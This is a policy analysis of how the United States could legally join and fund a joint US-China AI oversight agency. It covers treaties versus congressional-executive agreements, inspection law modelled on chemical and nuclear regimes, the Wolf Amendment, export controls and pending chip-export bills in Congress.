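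Congress more often approves big trade agreements, such as the one that created the World Trade Organization, after the president has negotiated the text. Since 1974 it has often agreed in advance to vote on trade agreements by a deadline and without amendments, a procedure called fast track. A joint agency would benefit greatly from the same promise, because otherwise lawmakers could rewrite the text and China would have to negotiate again. But Congress would first have to pass a law creating the procedure, and opponents could filibuster that law.

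Congress has also passed laws under which the president submits an agreement and it takes effect after a set period unless Congress passes a resolution against it (Congressional Research Service, 2023). An agreement with China on civilian nuclear cooperation came into force this way in 2015. The president can veto such a resolution, so in practice opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to block an agreement, whereas a treaty's supporters need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. That difference is probably why Congress would be reluctant to give any president this power over an AI agreement with China.

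The United States belongs to several major international bodies because Congress passed ordinary laws authorising it to join. The first important one was the International Labour Organization (ILO), which drafts labour standards that each country may then adopt or refuse. The Treaty of Versailles had created the ILO, so the United States stayed out when the Senate rejected the treaty. In June 1934 Congress passed a joint resolution, which has the force of law, authorising Franklin Roosevelt to accept membership. The resolution stated that the country would take on no obligations under the League of Nations covenant. Supporters also said that membership itself imposed no binding obligations, a doubtful claim that made the vote easier.

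Joining the two Bretton Woods bodies, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, was a much bigger commitment. The 1945 law committed nearly $6 billion to them and passed by 345–18 in the House and 61–16 in the Senate. Congress kept some control by forbidding the president to accept amendments to their founding agreements, or to change the American share of the Fund, unless Congress passed another law. In 1957, senators attached a similar condition on amendments to the IAEA statute.

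In 1948 a Republican Congress let Truman, a Democrat, take the country into the World Health Organization, which the Soviet Union had already joined. Congress capped the annual dues and recorded its understanding that membership did not commit the United States to pass any particular health law.

So Congress has used ordinary laws to bring the United States into permanent organisations, including some expensive ones and one that included its main rival. But none of these bodies could send inspectors into private American buildings, and Congress twice explicitly recorded how little it was promising.

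### Can a law replace a treaty?

The Constitution mentions only treaties, and scholars still disagree about how far ordinary laws can replace them. Opponents of a joint agency would raise this dispute.

In *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995), Bruce Ackerman and David Golove defended full interchangeability, the view that an ordinary law can approve anything a treaty can. They argued that the rule had changed in the 1940s. Many Americans blamed the Senate's rejection of the League of Nations for helping to cause the Second World War, and in 1945 the House voted for a constitutional amendment to replace the two-thirds vote with a majority of each house. Senators avoided the amendment by accepting ordinary laws for agreements such as Bretton Woods. But the amendment never passed, and if politicians can change the Constitution by threatening to amend it, the formal amendment process doesn't protect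 very much.

Laurence Tribe made an objection of this kind in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* (1995), arguing that the framers' demanding procedure for treaties would mean little if a president could pick an easier one. This is probably the most natural reading of the Constitution's text, but it would rule out too much. Ackerman and Golove answered that it would make a great deal of settled American diplomacy unconstitutional, and Tribe had no clear test for telling a treaty from a lesser agreement.

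John Yoo took a middle position in *Laws as Treaties?* (2001). He argued that ordinary laws can approve agreements on subjects that Congress regulates anyway, such as trade, but that important agreements on other subjects, such as arms control, require treaties. His position fits past practice better than either extreme, though not perfectly. Presidents still use treaties for taxes and foreign investment, which Congress can plainly regulate, and Congress approved a major arms agreement by ordinary law in 1972.

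On Yoo's view, whether a joint agency needs a two-thirds Senate vote depends largely on its purpose. Congress could approve an agency that set safety standards for commercial models, because training those models is commerce. An agency meant to stop a military race between the two countries would look like arms control and need 67 votes. Most proposals would have the agency do both.

Oona Hathaway's *Treaties' End* (2008) went further than Yoo, arguing that the United States could and should put almost everything it now does by treaty through both houses of Congress. The House would get a say, 34 senators could no longer block an agreement, and the same law could make the agreement enforceable at home. The best reply is that presidents have kept sending arms control and human rights agreements to the Senate, and have accepted defeat on some that had a majority but not two-thirds. They probably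 wouldn't have done that if they thought they could freely use the other route. Hathaway conceded that giving up treaties entirely might take a constitutional amendment.

In *Presidential Control over International Law* (2018), Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith argue that the choice between the two votes is no longer the main problem. They say presidents now make many agreements under old and vague statutes, or with no clear permission at all, so nobody in Congress votes on the text. A defender can reply that most of these agreements are minor and that Congress can pass a law to stop the practice, though the president can veto that law. Bradley and Goldsmith's objection would clearly apply to an AI agency that a president based on an old law about scientific cooperation, but Congress could largely avoid it by approving the agency by name.

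Legal opinion has become less certain. In 1987 the American Law Institute, an influential association of judges, lawyers and scholars, called full interchangeability the prevailing view. In the introduction to the institute's new draft, *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States (Phase II)*, Bradley, Hathaway and William Dodge instead call it "unclear and contested" which agreements must go to the Senate. The institute's members approved the draft with amendments in 2026, so lawyers may now cite it as the institute's position.

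Judges will probably decline to rule on whether an agreement needed the two-thirds vote. In 2001 a federal appeals court declined to decide whether NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, should have been a treaty, because it considered this a political question. A law creating a joint agency would therefore very likely survive a lawsuit. Senators who care about the two-thirds vote might be a bigger obstacle, because they would oppose the law for bypassing it.

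### The statute on limiting arms

Those senators could also cite section 2573(b) of title 22 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1961. It requires either a treaty or new legislation for any action under an Act of Congress that would oblige the United States to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner".

A nonbinding cap on AI would fall outside this rule because it wouldn't oblige the country to do anything. A binding cap on civilian training probably would too. Few people would call a general-purpose model an armament, and a nearby section of the same law lists "armaments" separately from "technology with potential military application", so Congress seems to have regarded them as different things. Congress also narrowed the rule in 1994 by adding the words about military significance.

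The answer changes if the cap covers the Pentagon, because barring the armed forces from training or using models above the cap for cyber operations or choosing targets would restrict their means of fighting in a way that most officers would call significant.

A cap that formally applies only to private companies is the hard case when the armed forces buy those companies' models. A senator could fairly argue that limiting the companies also limits the armed forces. The wording of the statute doesn't settle this, though the argument gets stronger as the military relies more on commercial AI.

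The statute's wording covers only action under an Act of Congress, so a president could try to get round it by claiming to act under the Constitution alone. Justice Department lawyers might object, because the department concluded in *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972) that Congress had meant to prevent the president "from acting on his own" in limiting arms.

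The statute is a smaller obstacle to a joint agency than it appears. It would mainly rule out a sole executive agreement, which couldn't bind private developers anyway. It also strengthens the case for using ordinary legislation, because in it Congress allowed new legislation to take the place of a treaty even for weapons.

### The 1972 precedent

Congress used that option for SALT I, the first big nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union. Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The State Department (1972) recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate as a treaty and the Interim Agreement to both houses, because the Interim Agreement was "limited in scope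 and time" and would only apply until the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty.

The House approved the Interim Agreement 330–7 in August (Voteview). It met more resistance in the Senate, where Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, objected that it let the Soviets keep more launchers. His amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with inferior forces, and senators adopted it 56–35 (Voteview). The House accepted the Senate's version 308–4 (Voteview), and the resolution became law on 30 September (U.S. Congress, 1972), about four months after the agreement was signed. Nixon called the agreement "the beginning of a process".

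The two governments had meanwhile agreed to do nothing that the agreements would forbid. The Justice Department found this standstill lawful because Nixon was asking Congress for approval and only preserving the situation until it decided. The standstill was easy to carry out because the government owned the weapons. The defence secretary suspended work on a missile defence site in Montana, and the Pentagon could cancel its contracts with builders. A president who made the same promise about AI could not suspend a training run at a private company.

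SALT I also offers a small precedent for a joint body. The ABM Treaty set up a US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission, where each side could raise suspected violations of the treaty or the Interim Agreement and volunteer information about its own conduct. The commission had no inspectors. Each country checked the other by "national technical means", as the text reproduced in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement* calls them. These were chiefly satellites, which can count missile silos but can't see what software is running in a data centre.

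The Interim Agreement is a precedent, though a weak one, for using ordinary law to approve limits on both American weapons and a rival's. It was temporary, it accompanied a treaty, and hardly anyone in the House voted against it. Senators then insisted on a treaty for its successor, SALT II, and from 1991 they routinely attached declarations that significant arms agreements need the two-thirds vote. Presidents have generally complied. The precedent would best support a similarly modest agreement, such as a five-year limit on the largest training runs while the two countries negotiated a permanent treaty.

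### Four Republicans instead of eleven

From January 2027, if all 56 Democratic senators were in favour, an ordinary law would need only four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, while a treaty would need eleven to pass. The law would also need a majority in the House and the president's signature.

A treaty would need more than a two-thirds vote in the Senate, because an agency with inspectors would also need money and implementing legislation. Its supporters would have to find 67 senators for the treaty, then 60 senators and a House majority for the law. With a congressional-executive agreement, they could approve, fund and implement the agency in one law.

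Supporters would need at least four Republicans, but some Democrats may object to working with Beijing at all, and each of them would have to be replaced with another Republican. House leaders could also refuse to schedule a vote. Congress can't use this route to found an agency that the president doesn't want. It would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto, and even then it couldn't make him negotiate with China or accept membership.

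If a president wants an agency, the lower threshold for a law could easily decide whether it is approved. If the same share of Republicans supported it as backed the disability rights convention in 2012, it would have too few votes in the new Senate for a treaty but comfortably enough for a law.

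## Money, immunities and inspection powers that Congress controls

A vote in the Senate or in both houses could make the United States a member of a joint agency. Membership alone would not fund the agency, protect it from American lawsuits or give its inspectors access to data centres. Congress can provide for all three in the law that approves the agreement or years later, but it may never do so.

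### Dues

The Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation, which is a law releasing money for a stated purpose. Neither a treaty nor an executive agreement counts as one. If a president ratified a treaty with annual dues, the United States would owe the money under international law, but no official could lawfully pay it until both houses of Congress had voted to appropriate it.

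The US contribution to an AI agency would probably be small. The United States pays roughly a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, which is more than €100 million a year, and an AI agency would start with far fewer staff. The annual vote in Congress is a bigger problem than the amount, because Congress can attach conditions to the money each time.

Congress can force the United States to stop funding an international agency, as it did with UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural body. A 1982 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, barred American contributions if UNESCO took steps to license journalists or censor the press. Two later laws barred funding for UN bodies that admitted Palestine as a member state. When UNESCO did so in 2011, Barack Obama's administration had to stop paying at once, although it wanted to stay in and had been supplying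 22 per cent of the budget. The United States lost its vote two years later. After it left, China became the largest contributor of dues.

Congress could treat a joint agency the same way, for example by forbidding US payments if a Chinese official ran the inspections. The United States would then belong to an agency that the president couldn't fund and that relied increasingly on Beijing's money.

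Inspections also cost the host country money. In 1999 Congress told the State Department to reimburse the FBI up to $2 million over two years for escorting chemical weapons inspectors, according to the U.S. Code.

### Legal status

An agency with staff or files in the United States would want protection from American courts. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives qualifying bodies the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that this immunity has the same limits too, so people can sue these bodies over commercial activities. The Act also protects their property from searches and makes their archives inviolable.

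Immunity for the agency's archives may matter most for AI, because companies would hesitate to share details of their models with it if a competitor could demand the agency's files in a lawsuit.

The president grants these protections by executive order. But the act, as set out in the U.S. Code, allows this only for bodies in which the United States takes part under a treaty, or under an act of Congress that authorises participation or appropriates money for it. A line in a budget law is enough to meet this condition. Eisenhower designated the IAEA on 31 August 1957, three days after the law on American participation was enacted. Bill Clinton designated the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, about seven weeks after the Senate approved that treaty. The president can revoke a designation at any time,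 for any reason.

An agency based only on a sole executive agreement would fail the test. Congress has sometimes legislated separately for bodies outside the usual categories, such as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and Hong Kong's trade offices. Trump granted immunities to the Board of Peace by executive order in 2026, although US membership had no clear basis in statute. A president could try the same for an AI agency, but anyone who sued the agency could ask a judge to find the order invalid.

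Putting the agency's headquarters abroad, like the IAEA's in Vienna, would avoid much of the difficulty. Inspectors who came to the United States would still want legal immunity.

### Duties on private companies

Some international agreements are self-executing, which means American courts can apply them directly. Others, like the treaties in *Medellín*, are non-self-executing, so courts can't enforce them until Congress passes implementing legislation.

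Any agreement that regulated AI companies would almost certainly be non-self-executing, meaning that US courts could not enforce it until Congress passed a law to implement it. Senators often attach a declaration to that effect, and lawyers generally accept that an agreement cannot create a federal crime by itself. If the agreement required each country to ensure that its developers reported large training runs, that duty would fall on the United States. OpenAI would not have to report anything until a law specified which companies must report, to which department, and the penalty for refusing.

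Congress would have to draft such a law carefully. The law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention copied the treaty's very broad definition of a chemical weapon. Federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread chemicals on the car and door of her husband's lover, who burned her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out Bond's conviction because Congress hadn't clearly shown that it meant to cover local crimes like hers. Washington and Beijing don't yet agree on what to call AI, so their treaty definitions may well be vague. If Congress copied them, companies would have a good argument that the law didn't cover them.

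### How chemical weapons inspectors get in

The chemical weapons law is also the best American model for inspections of private property. Congress passed it in October 1998, eighteen months after the Senate approved the treaty, and Clinton did not assign the work to departments until June 1999. It works roughly like this:

1. The OPCW tells the State Department which site it wants to inspect. No inspection can go ahead without the department's authorisation.
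2. For a routine inspection, the department notifies the owner in writing, within six hours if possible, and names the inspectors.
3. The government asks the owner for consent. The U.S. Code lets the owner refuse "for any reason or no reason".
4. If the owner refuses, the government asks a judge for a warrant.
5. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors.

For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which doesn't require suspicion of wrongdoing. The judge must issue it promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the treaty covers the site and that the OPCW chose the site by the agreed procedure. For a challenge inspection, which another member country requests because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Congress also limited how often most plants can face routine inspections.

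The law protects trade secrets. Inspectors normally can't see research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it, and their samples can't leave the country for analysis. Under the U.S. Code, an official or inspector who knowingly leaks protected business information can go to prison for up to five years. If an inspector takes or reveals a company's secrets without authorisation, the company can sue the US government for compensation.

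The president can also refuse any inspection that he decides "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". This power goes beyond the convention, which obliges members to accept challenge inspections. Apparently no country has ever requested one, so nobody knows what would happen if a president refused.

### More than ten years for a voluntary protocol

The United States took much longer to accept wider inspections by the IAEA. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons partly in places close to sites the agency was inspecting. In response, the IAEA drafted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives it more information and access. Countries that already had nuclear weapons didn't have to accept it, but many other countries urged the United States to do so voluntarily, so that their own nuclear industries would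 not be at a disadvantage.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1998 | The United States signs its version |
| May 2002 | George W. Bush submits it to the Senate |
| March 2004 | The Senate consents |
| December 2006 | Congress passes the implementing law |
| February 2008 | Bush orders departments to carry out the law |
| January 2009 | The protocol enters into force |

The Foreign Relations Committee backed the protocol 19–0, so open opposition explains little of the delay. Arms Control Today reported that the Defense Department had worried about how much inspectors could see. After the Senate consented, congressional committees argued over which should handle the bill. *Congress Appears in No Rush to Pass Additional Protocol Implementing Legislation*, published by the Arms Control Association, reports that a staff member mainly blamed these disputes, because the bill began in the Foreign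 Relations Committee but warrants usually fell to the Judiciary Committee. The government also had to prepare rules and assess the security of sites. The protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009, more than ten and a half years after signature, according to the IAEA's *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*.

All this was for a protocol whose national security exclusion lets the United States withhold information or deny access wherever inspectors might learn about activities of "direct national security significance". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) records officials' testimony that the country could do this without explanation and that the IAEA had no right to object. Where the government admits inspectors, it can use "managed access", which may mean removing papers, covering equipment or logging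 off computers.

The IAEA could accept such a wide exclusion because everyone already knew the United States had nuclear weapons, and the agency wasn't trying to catch it making them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted that since 1993 the agency had inspected American sites only at the government's request, to check material no longer needed for weapons. A joint AI agency would have to check whether each founder was keeping its promises, and its inspections would prove very little if either founder could exclude any site without explanation.

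### Chinese inspectors at a data centre

Suppose Congress has passed an AI law modelled on these two, and the agency asks to send six inspectors, two of them Chinese, to a privately owned data centre in Texas.

The inspectors' work might be fairly simple at first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter agreement led by the United States and China. Inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access to the chips to check how they are used, which the paper acknowledges risks leaking sensitive information.

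The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an owner turns them away, but that they can get one under a neutral inspection plan without suspecting a violation. A one-day visit to count chips would fit this rule well, but permanent cameras would fit it badly because a warrant of the kind used for chemical plants must state when the inspection will end.

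Getting a warrant could also take too long, because an operator could stop a forbidden training run in minutes. The law implementing the Additional Protocol allows entry without a warrant or consent when inspectors give two hours' notice or less, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". Courts would have to decide when it is. They allow warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as gun sales, but AI has no comparable history of regulation. Congress could start to create one by requiring a federal licence for large data centres and making access a condition of the licence, though this would be a much more ambitious law.

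**Compensation.** The government must pay when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that a permanent cable television installation on a landlord's building was a taking, even though it occupied very little space. A fixed security camera might be one too, though the government would probably owe little for it, and a 2021 decision suggests that access required as a condition of a licence often isn't a taking. The Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so the government could owe billions if an inspector stole a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

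A claim might work as it does under the chemical weapons law, where the company must first present enough evidence that an inspector took or revealed its secrets, and the government must then disprove it. Under the U.S. Code, the court must consider, among other things, whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. That test makes sense for an unusual chemical process, but competing AI laboratories often reach similar results within months, so a Chinese company's ordinary progress could look like theft.

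If the government lost, the law would require it to try to recover the money. A country that knowingly helped an inspector leak secrets would face at least five years of sanctions, including a ban on landings by airlines it owned. If that country were China, the ban could stop Air China's flights to the United States. The president could waive the sanctions on national security grounds, but a dispute over one inspection could still become a serious diplomatic quarrel.

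An AI law couldn't simply copy the protection for research data either, because a data centre that trains new models produces little except research data. Congress would have to decide exactly which records inspectors could see, and companies would lobby hard to keep the list short.

If the data centre also ran classified models for the Pentagon, the president would probably refuse the inspection. Managed access, such as logging off the computers, wouldn't help much because it would hide the activity the inspectors had come to check. The company could move its classified work to a separate building, but then the agency couldn't tell whether a forbidden training run was going on inside. Beijing would surely demand the same exemption for its own military sites. The two governments could agree to limit how many chips each may exempt, but each would have to trust the other's count.

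**Visas.** The Additional Protocol gives the United States three months to reject a proposed inspector. Once it accepts an inspector, it must issue a visa within a month of a request. The chemical weapons law requires the president to give great weight to whether an inspector threatens national security or the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the president's decision. Neither law bars Chinese inspectors as a group. The Additional Protocol law excludes nationals of countries the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, but China isn't on that list.

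Congress could ban Chinese inspectors in an AI law, although the Senate dropped a similar condition on chemical weapons inspectors in 1997. The president could also reject Chinese inspectors individually. Beijing would then presumably reject Americans, leaving the work to people from other countries. This might be the most practical arrangement if both governments could find inspectors they trusted. Even a Chinese inspector with a visa might need an export licence to see some of the technology.

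A law like the two existing ones could probably let an inspection team into the building for a short, announced visit. Nothing in either law suggests that Congress would easily accept the continuous access that stricter proposals require.

### Using powers that officials already have

Congress might not need to act, because American officials can already enter data centres for some purposes. Workplace safety inspectors can get warrants, and the Defense Production Act lets the president inspect premises and records when that is necessary to carry out the law.

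These powers might let an American official enter a site, but they don't clearly allow him to bring foreign inspectors. A judge would also want to know which law the inspection was meant to enforce, and no federal law yet limits the size of a training run. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. For chemical weapons, Congress expressly allowed officials to give confidential information to the OPCW and other member countries. It also barred workplace safety and environmental officials from accompanying the inspectors, presumably so that companies wouldn't fear a search for unrelated violations. Companies would have the same fear if such officials were used for AI inspections.

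Inspection by consent is more promising. Some AI companies already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models, and a company could also admit international inspectors, subject to export controls. The president could encourage this through federal contracts. But a company with something to hide could refuse, and companies might ask Congress to limit the pressure. Congress set such a limit in the chemical weapons law. For purposes related to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government may not make anyone give up constitutional rights in return for a contract or benefit.

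American officials could also inspect data centres themselves and send Beijing a summary. Congress might find this easier to accept, but China would be relying on the honesty of the government it wanted to check.

### Functions that need no new powers

Several useful functions would need little or nothing from Congress.

| Function | New money from Congress | Immunities in the United States | Implementing law |
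|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline between governments | No | No | No |
| Meetings on testing methods, using public information | No | No | No |
| Permanent secretariat abroad, funded by dues | Yes | Only for staff and property in the United States | No |
| Compulsory incident reports from companies | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Inspections with the owner's consent | Probably | Probably | Perhaps, to protect secrets and pay for leaks |
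| Inspections against the owner's wishes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The hotline would still depend on companies volunteering information, and officials would need their permission to pass trade secrets to Beijing.

Both governments can also check some things remotely, for example by using satellites to spot large data centres under construction. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would report their own location, which could replace visits to count them. The chips would need better protection against tampering, and Congress would probably still have to pass a law requiring American companies to use them.

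## Laws that restrict cooperation with China

A hotline or meetings on testing methods would need no new law, but existing laws could still obstruct them. A few bar particular parts of the US government from working with China, even on harmless projects. Most others allow joint work but control which technology Americans can transfer.

### The Wolf Amendment

The best-known ban on joint work is the Wolf Amendment, a spending restriction named after Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on science budgets. Congress first passed it in April 2011 and has kept renewing it. The current version is section 526 of the 2026 law that funds the Commerce and Justice departments and several science agencies (Congressional Record, 2026).

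The clause covers only NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. Neither may spend money from that law on any policy, programme or contract to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or with a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically authorises it. NASA also may not host official Chinese visitors in its buildings.

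There is an exception, which the 2011 version lacked. NASA or OSTP can go ahead if it consults the FBI and then certifies that the activity:

- poses no risk of giving China technology, data or other information with national security or economic security implications
- will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

It must send this certification to the FBI and to the appropriations committees of both houses at least 30 days ahead, with the agenda, main participants, place and date. The committees don't have to approve it.

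"No risk" is a very demanding standard, and cooperation that requires 30 days' notice would be useless in an emergency. NASA has still managed some cooperation. In early 2021, it exchanged orbital data with China to keep their spacecraft around Mars from colliding, which is quite close to what an AI incident channel would do.

The Wolf Amendment would affect a joint AI agency less than its wording suggests. It doesn't cover the Treasury, which leads the AI talks, or the State and Energy departments. It doesn't name the Commerce Department either, although Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is funded by the same law as NASA. Another section of that law only requires Commerce to report every quarter on its employees' official trips to China. The main loss from the amendment would be the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose staff helped write Trump's 2025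 AI plan and would be obvious choices for a US delegation.

The ban also applies only to work done "bilaterally", so it would probably not cover an agency with ten founding members, though it would cover one with only two. Officials sometimes read the clause too broadly. In 2013 NASA staff turned Chinese scientists away from an astronomy conference in California, and NASA reversed the decision after Wolf pointed out that his amendment didn't cover such conferences. Cautious officials might likewise avoid a joint agency, even where the law allowed them to take part.

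Because the clause is part of a budget law, Congress has to keep renewing it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), a draft of the current stopgap law, extended the 2026 funding and its conditions until 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that lawmakers expect another stopgap lasting into February or March, which would presumably keep the clause too.

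Some members of Congress want to make the Wolf Amendment permanent. PolicyRisk's *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* describes a House bill that would add the National Space Council to the two bodies already covered. The bill would still not cover the departments that work on AI.

### The dispute over $3,500

OSTP broke the first Wolf clause within a month of its passage. Between 6 and 10 May 2011, OSTP's director, John Holdren, opened and closed a dialogue on innovation policy with China's science minister and spoke at a wider economic dialogue. The office also hosted a dinner for Chinese officials. OSTP estimated the total cost at about $3,500, including the time of nine employees.

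The Department of Justice's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) defended the meetings. It argued that the president alone decides the "time, scope, and objectives" of negotiations and who represents the country in them, so Congress can't use its control of spending to take over those decisions. It therefore concluded that the clause was unconstitutional when applied to diplomacy. In its view, the Constitution also protected spending on preparation, travel, translation, and even the dinner and small gifts.

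The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that OSTP had broken the law. In *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, GAO lawyer Armstrong (2011) told a House subcommittee that the clause was clear and that OSTP didn't deny doing what it prohibited. GAO also found that, by spending money Congress had made unavailable, OSTP had violated the Antideficiency Act, which bars officials from spending more than Congress has provided. GAO took no view on whether the clause was constitutional because it considered that a question for the courts, and no court seems to have ruled on it since.

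Congress can cut an office's budget even when the president has a decent constitutional argument for what the office did. In July 2011 the House Appropriations Committee recommended $3 million for OSTP, less than half of what the office had requested, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Chastise, Cut OSTP Because of China Dealings*. Behind the Black's *Congress has slashed the budget of John Holdren's White House Science Office* reports that the final cut was 32 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2013) notes that Congress also passed similar restrictions for the next two years.

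The Justice Department conceded in its opinion that Congress can restrict how officials carry out an agreement they have already negotiated, as long as the work isn't itself diplomatic. This is the most important part of the opinion for a joint agency. For example, if OSTP agreed on energy efficiency targets with China, the department accepted that Congress could refuse to pay for a conference where OSTP helped American businesses work out how to meet them. But Congress couldn't stop officials from reviewing how well the agreement was working to prepare for the next talks.

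By that reasoning, a president could send anyone he liked to negotiate an AI agency's founding text, and probably to represent the country on its board. Running joint tests of AI models looks much more like carrying out an agreement than negotiating one, and so would most of a permanent agency's daily work. If Congress extended the Wolf clause to the Commerce Department, even the president's lawyers would therefore find it hard to object to most of the effects.

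### Soldiers and weapons laboratories

Other laws restrict contact with Chinese officials on military subjects. A 1999 defence law forbids exchanges with the Chinese armed forces if exposing them to certain subjects, including nuclear operations and other advanced capabilities, would create a national security risk. The defence secretary decides whether an exchange poses such a risk. Talks about keeping humans in charge of military AI would probably be acceptable, since officers can discuss the principle without revealing how their systems work. Letting Chinese officers examine one of the Pentagon's models would be much harder to justify.

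The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories would be a natural place to test whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear bomb. But since 2025 a defence law has generally barred Chinese citizens from the laboratories' non-public areas. The energy secretary can grant waivers, or the two sides could meet somewhere else.

### Showing technology to a foreign national

The Commerce Department's export controls could affect a joint agency's technical work even if nothing left the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a visiting Chinese citizen, the rules treat this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Talking to the visitor or letting them look at equipment can also count if it reveals controlled technology. Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States are exempt.

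Letting a Chinese inspector count chips in a Texas data centre probably wouldn't trigger these rules, because the outside of a server reveals very little about how to make one, but showing the inspector the chip's design files could.

Joint evaluations of AI models could avoid most of the legal difficulty. Export controls don't cover published information, so experts could discuss any test that is already public. Each country could test its own models and send the other the scores, which would rarely reveal controlled technology. Chinese testers could probably query an American model over the internet without a licence if the developer kept the model on its own servers.

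The legality of handing over a model's weights is less clear. In January 2025 Joe Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the first export control specifically on the weights of the most powerful closed models. Trump's administration stopped enforcing the rule that May but did not formally replace it, as the former White House official David Feith (2026) told senators in *AI and the American Dream*. Other controls might still apply, depending on who received the weights. In practice, companies would refuse to hand over their weights long before the legal question was settled.

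Some useful tests would cause problems even if no weights were shared. Testers checking whether a model can help make a nerve agent need to know the right answers, which may be controlled or secret. Testers who ask a model thousands of questions could also use the replies to train a competing model. Feith calls this a distillation attack and says that Chinese laboratories already do it at scale. A joint agency would need strict rules about who could keep the results.

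The agency could also run into export controls if China chose certain organisations as partners. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that can't receive controlled American goods or technology without a licence. In 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, and Zhipu, one of China's main model developers. Americans can still talk to people at both, but they would need careful legal checks before sharing anything beyond public information.

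The executive branch can solve most of these problems without Congress. The Commerce Department can grant licences, normally after consulting other departments, and it already exempts some exports to the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate for their official work. It could write a similar exemption for an AI agency. Military technology is harder because the State Department's separate controls generally keep it from China, and Congress reinforced those controls by law after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The president can waive that law in the national interest, though few presidents would want to do so for AI weapons.

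### Chips and the pending defence bill

The executive branch has the same freedom over advanced chips, but Congress is about to reduce it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not leading chip, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) describes how this and earlier reversals turned chip controls into something the White House could bargain with. Many members of both parties objected.

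The rules also left Chinese companies free to rent American chips in data centres outside China and use them over the internet. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in November that a new Commerce Department rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

This is where the main rules and bills stood on 4 December 2026:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
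|---|---|---|
| January chip rule | Allows H200-class exports to China case by case, under conditions | In force |
| Remote access rule | Requires licences for chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| GAIN AI Act | Would have made chipmakers serve American customers first | Passed by the Senate in 2025, then dropped from that year's defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, Nvidia's next generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Due to go into the defence bill |
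| Chip Security Act | Would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Due to go into the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including Dutch and Japanese ones | Due to go into the defence bill |

Khawam reports that the GAIN AI Act failed after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The AI OVERWATCH Act has advanced further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–2 in January, and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

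On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval the leaders of both houses needed to include the three bills in the defence bill. They had yet to release the final text, which both houses must still pass and Trump must sign, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

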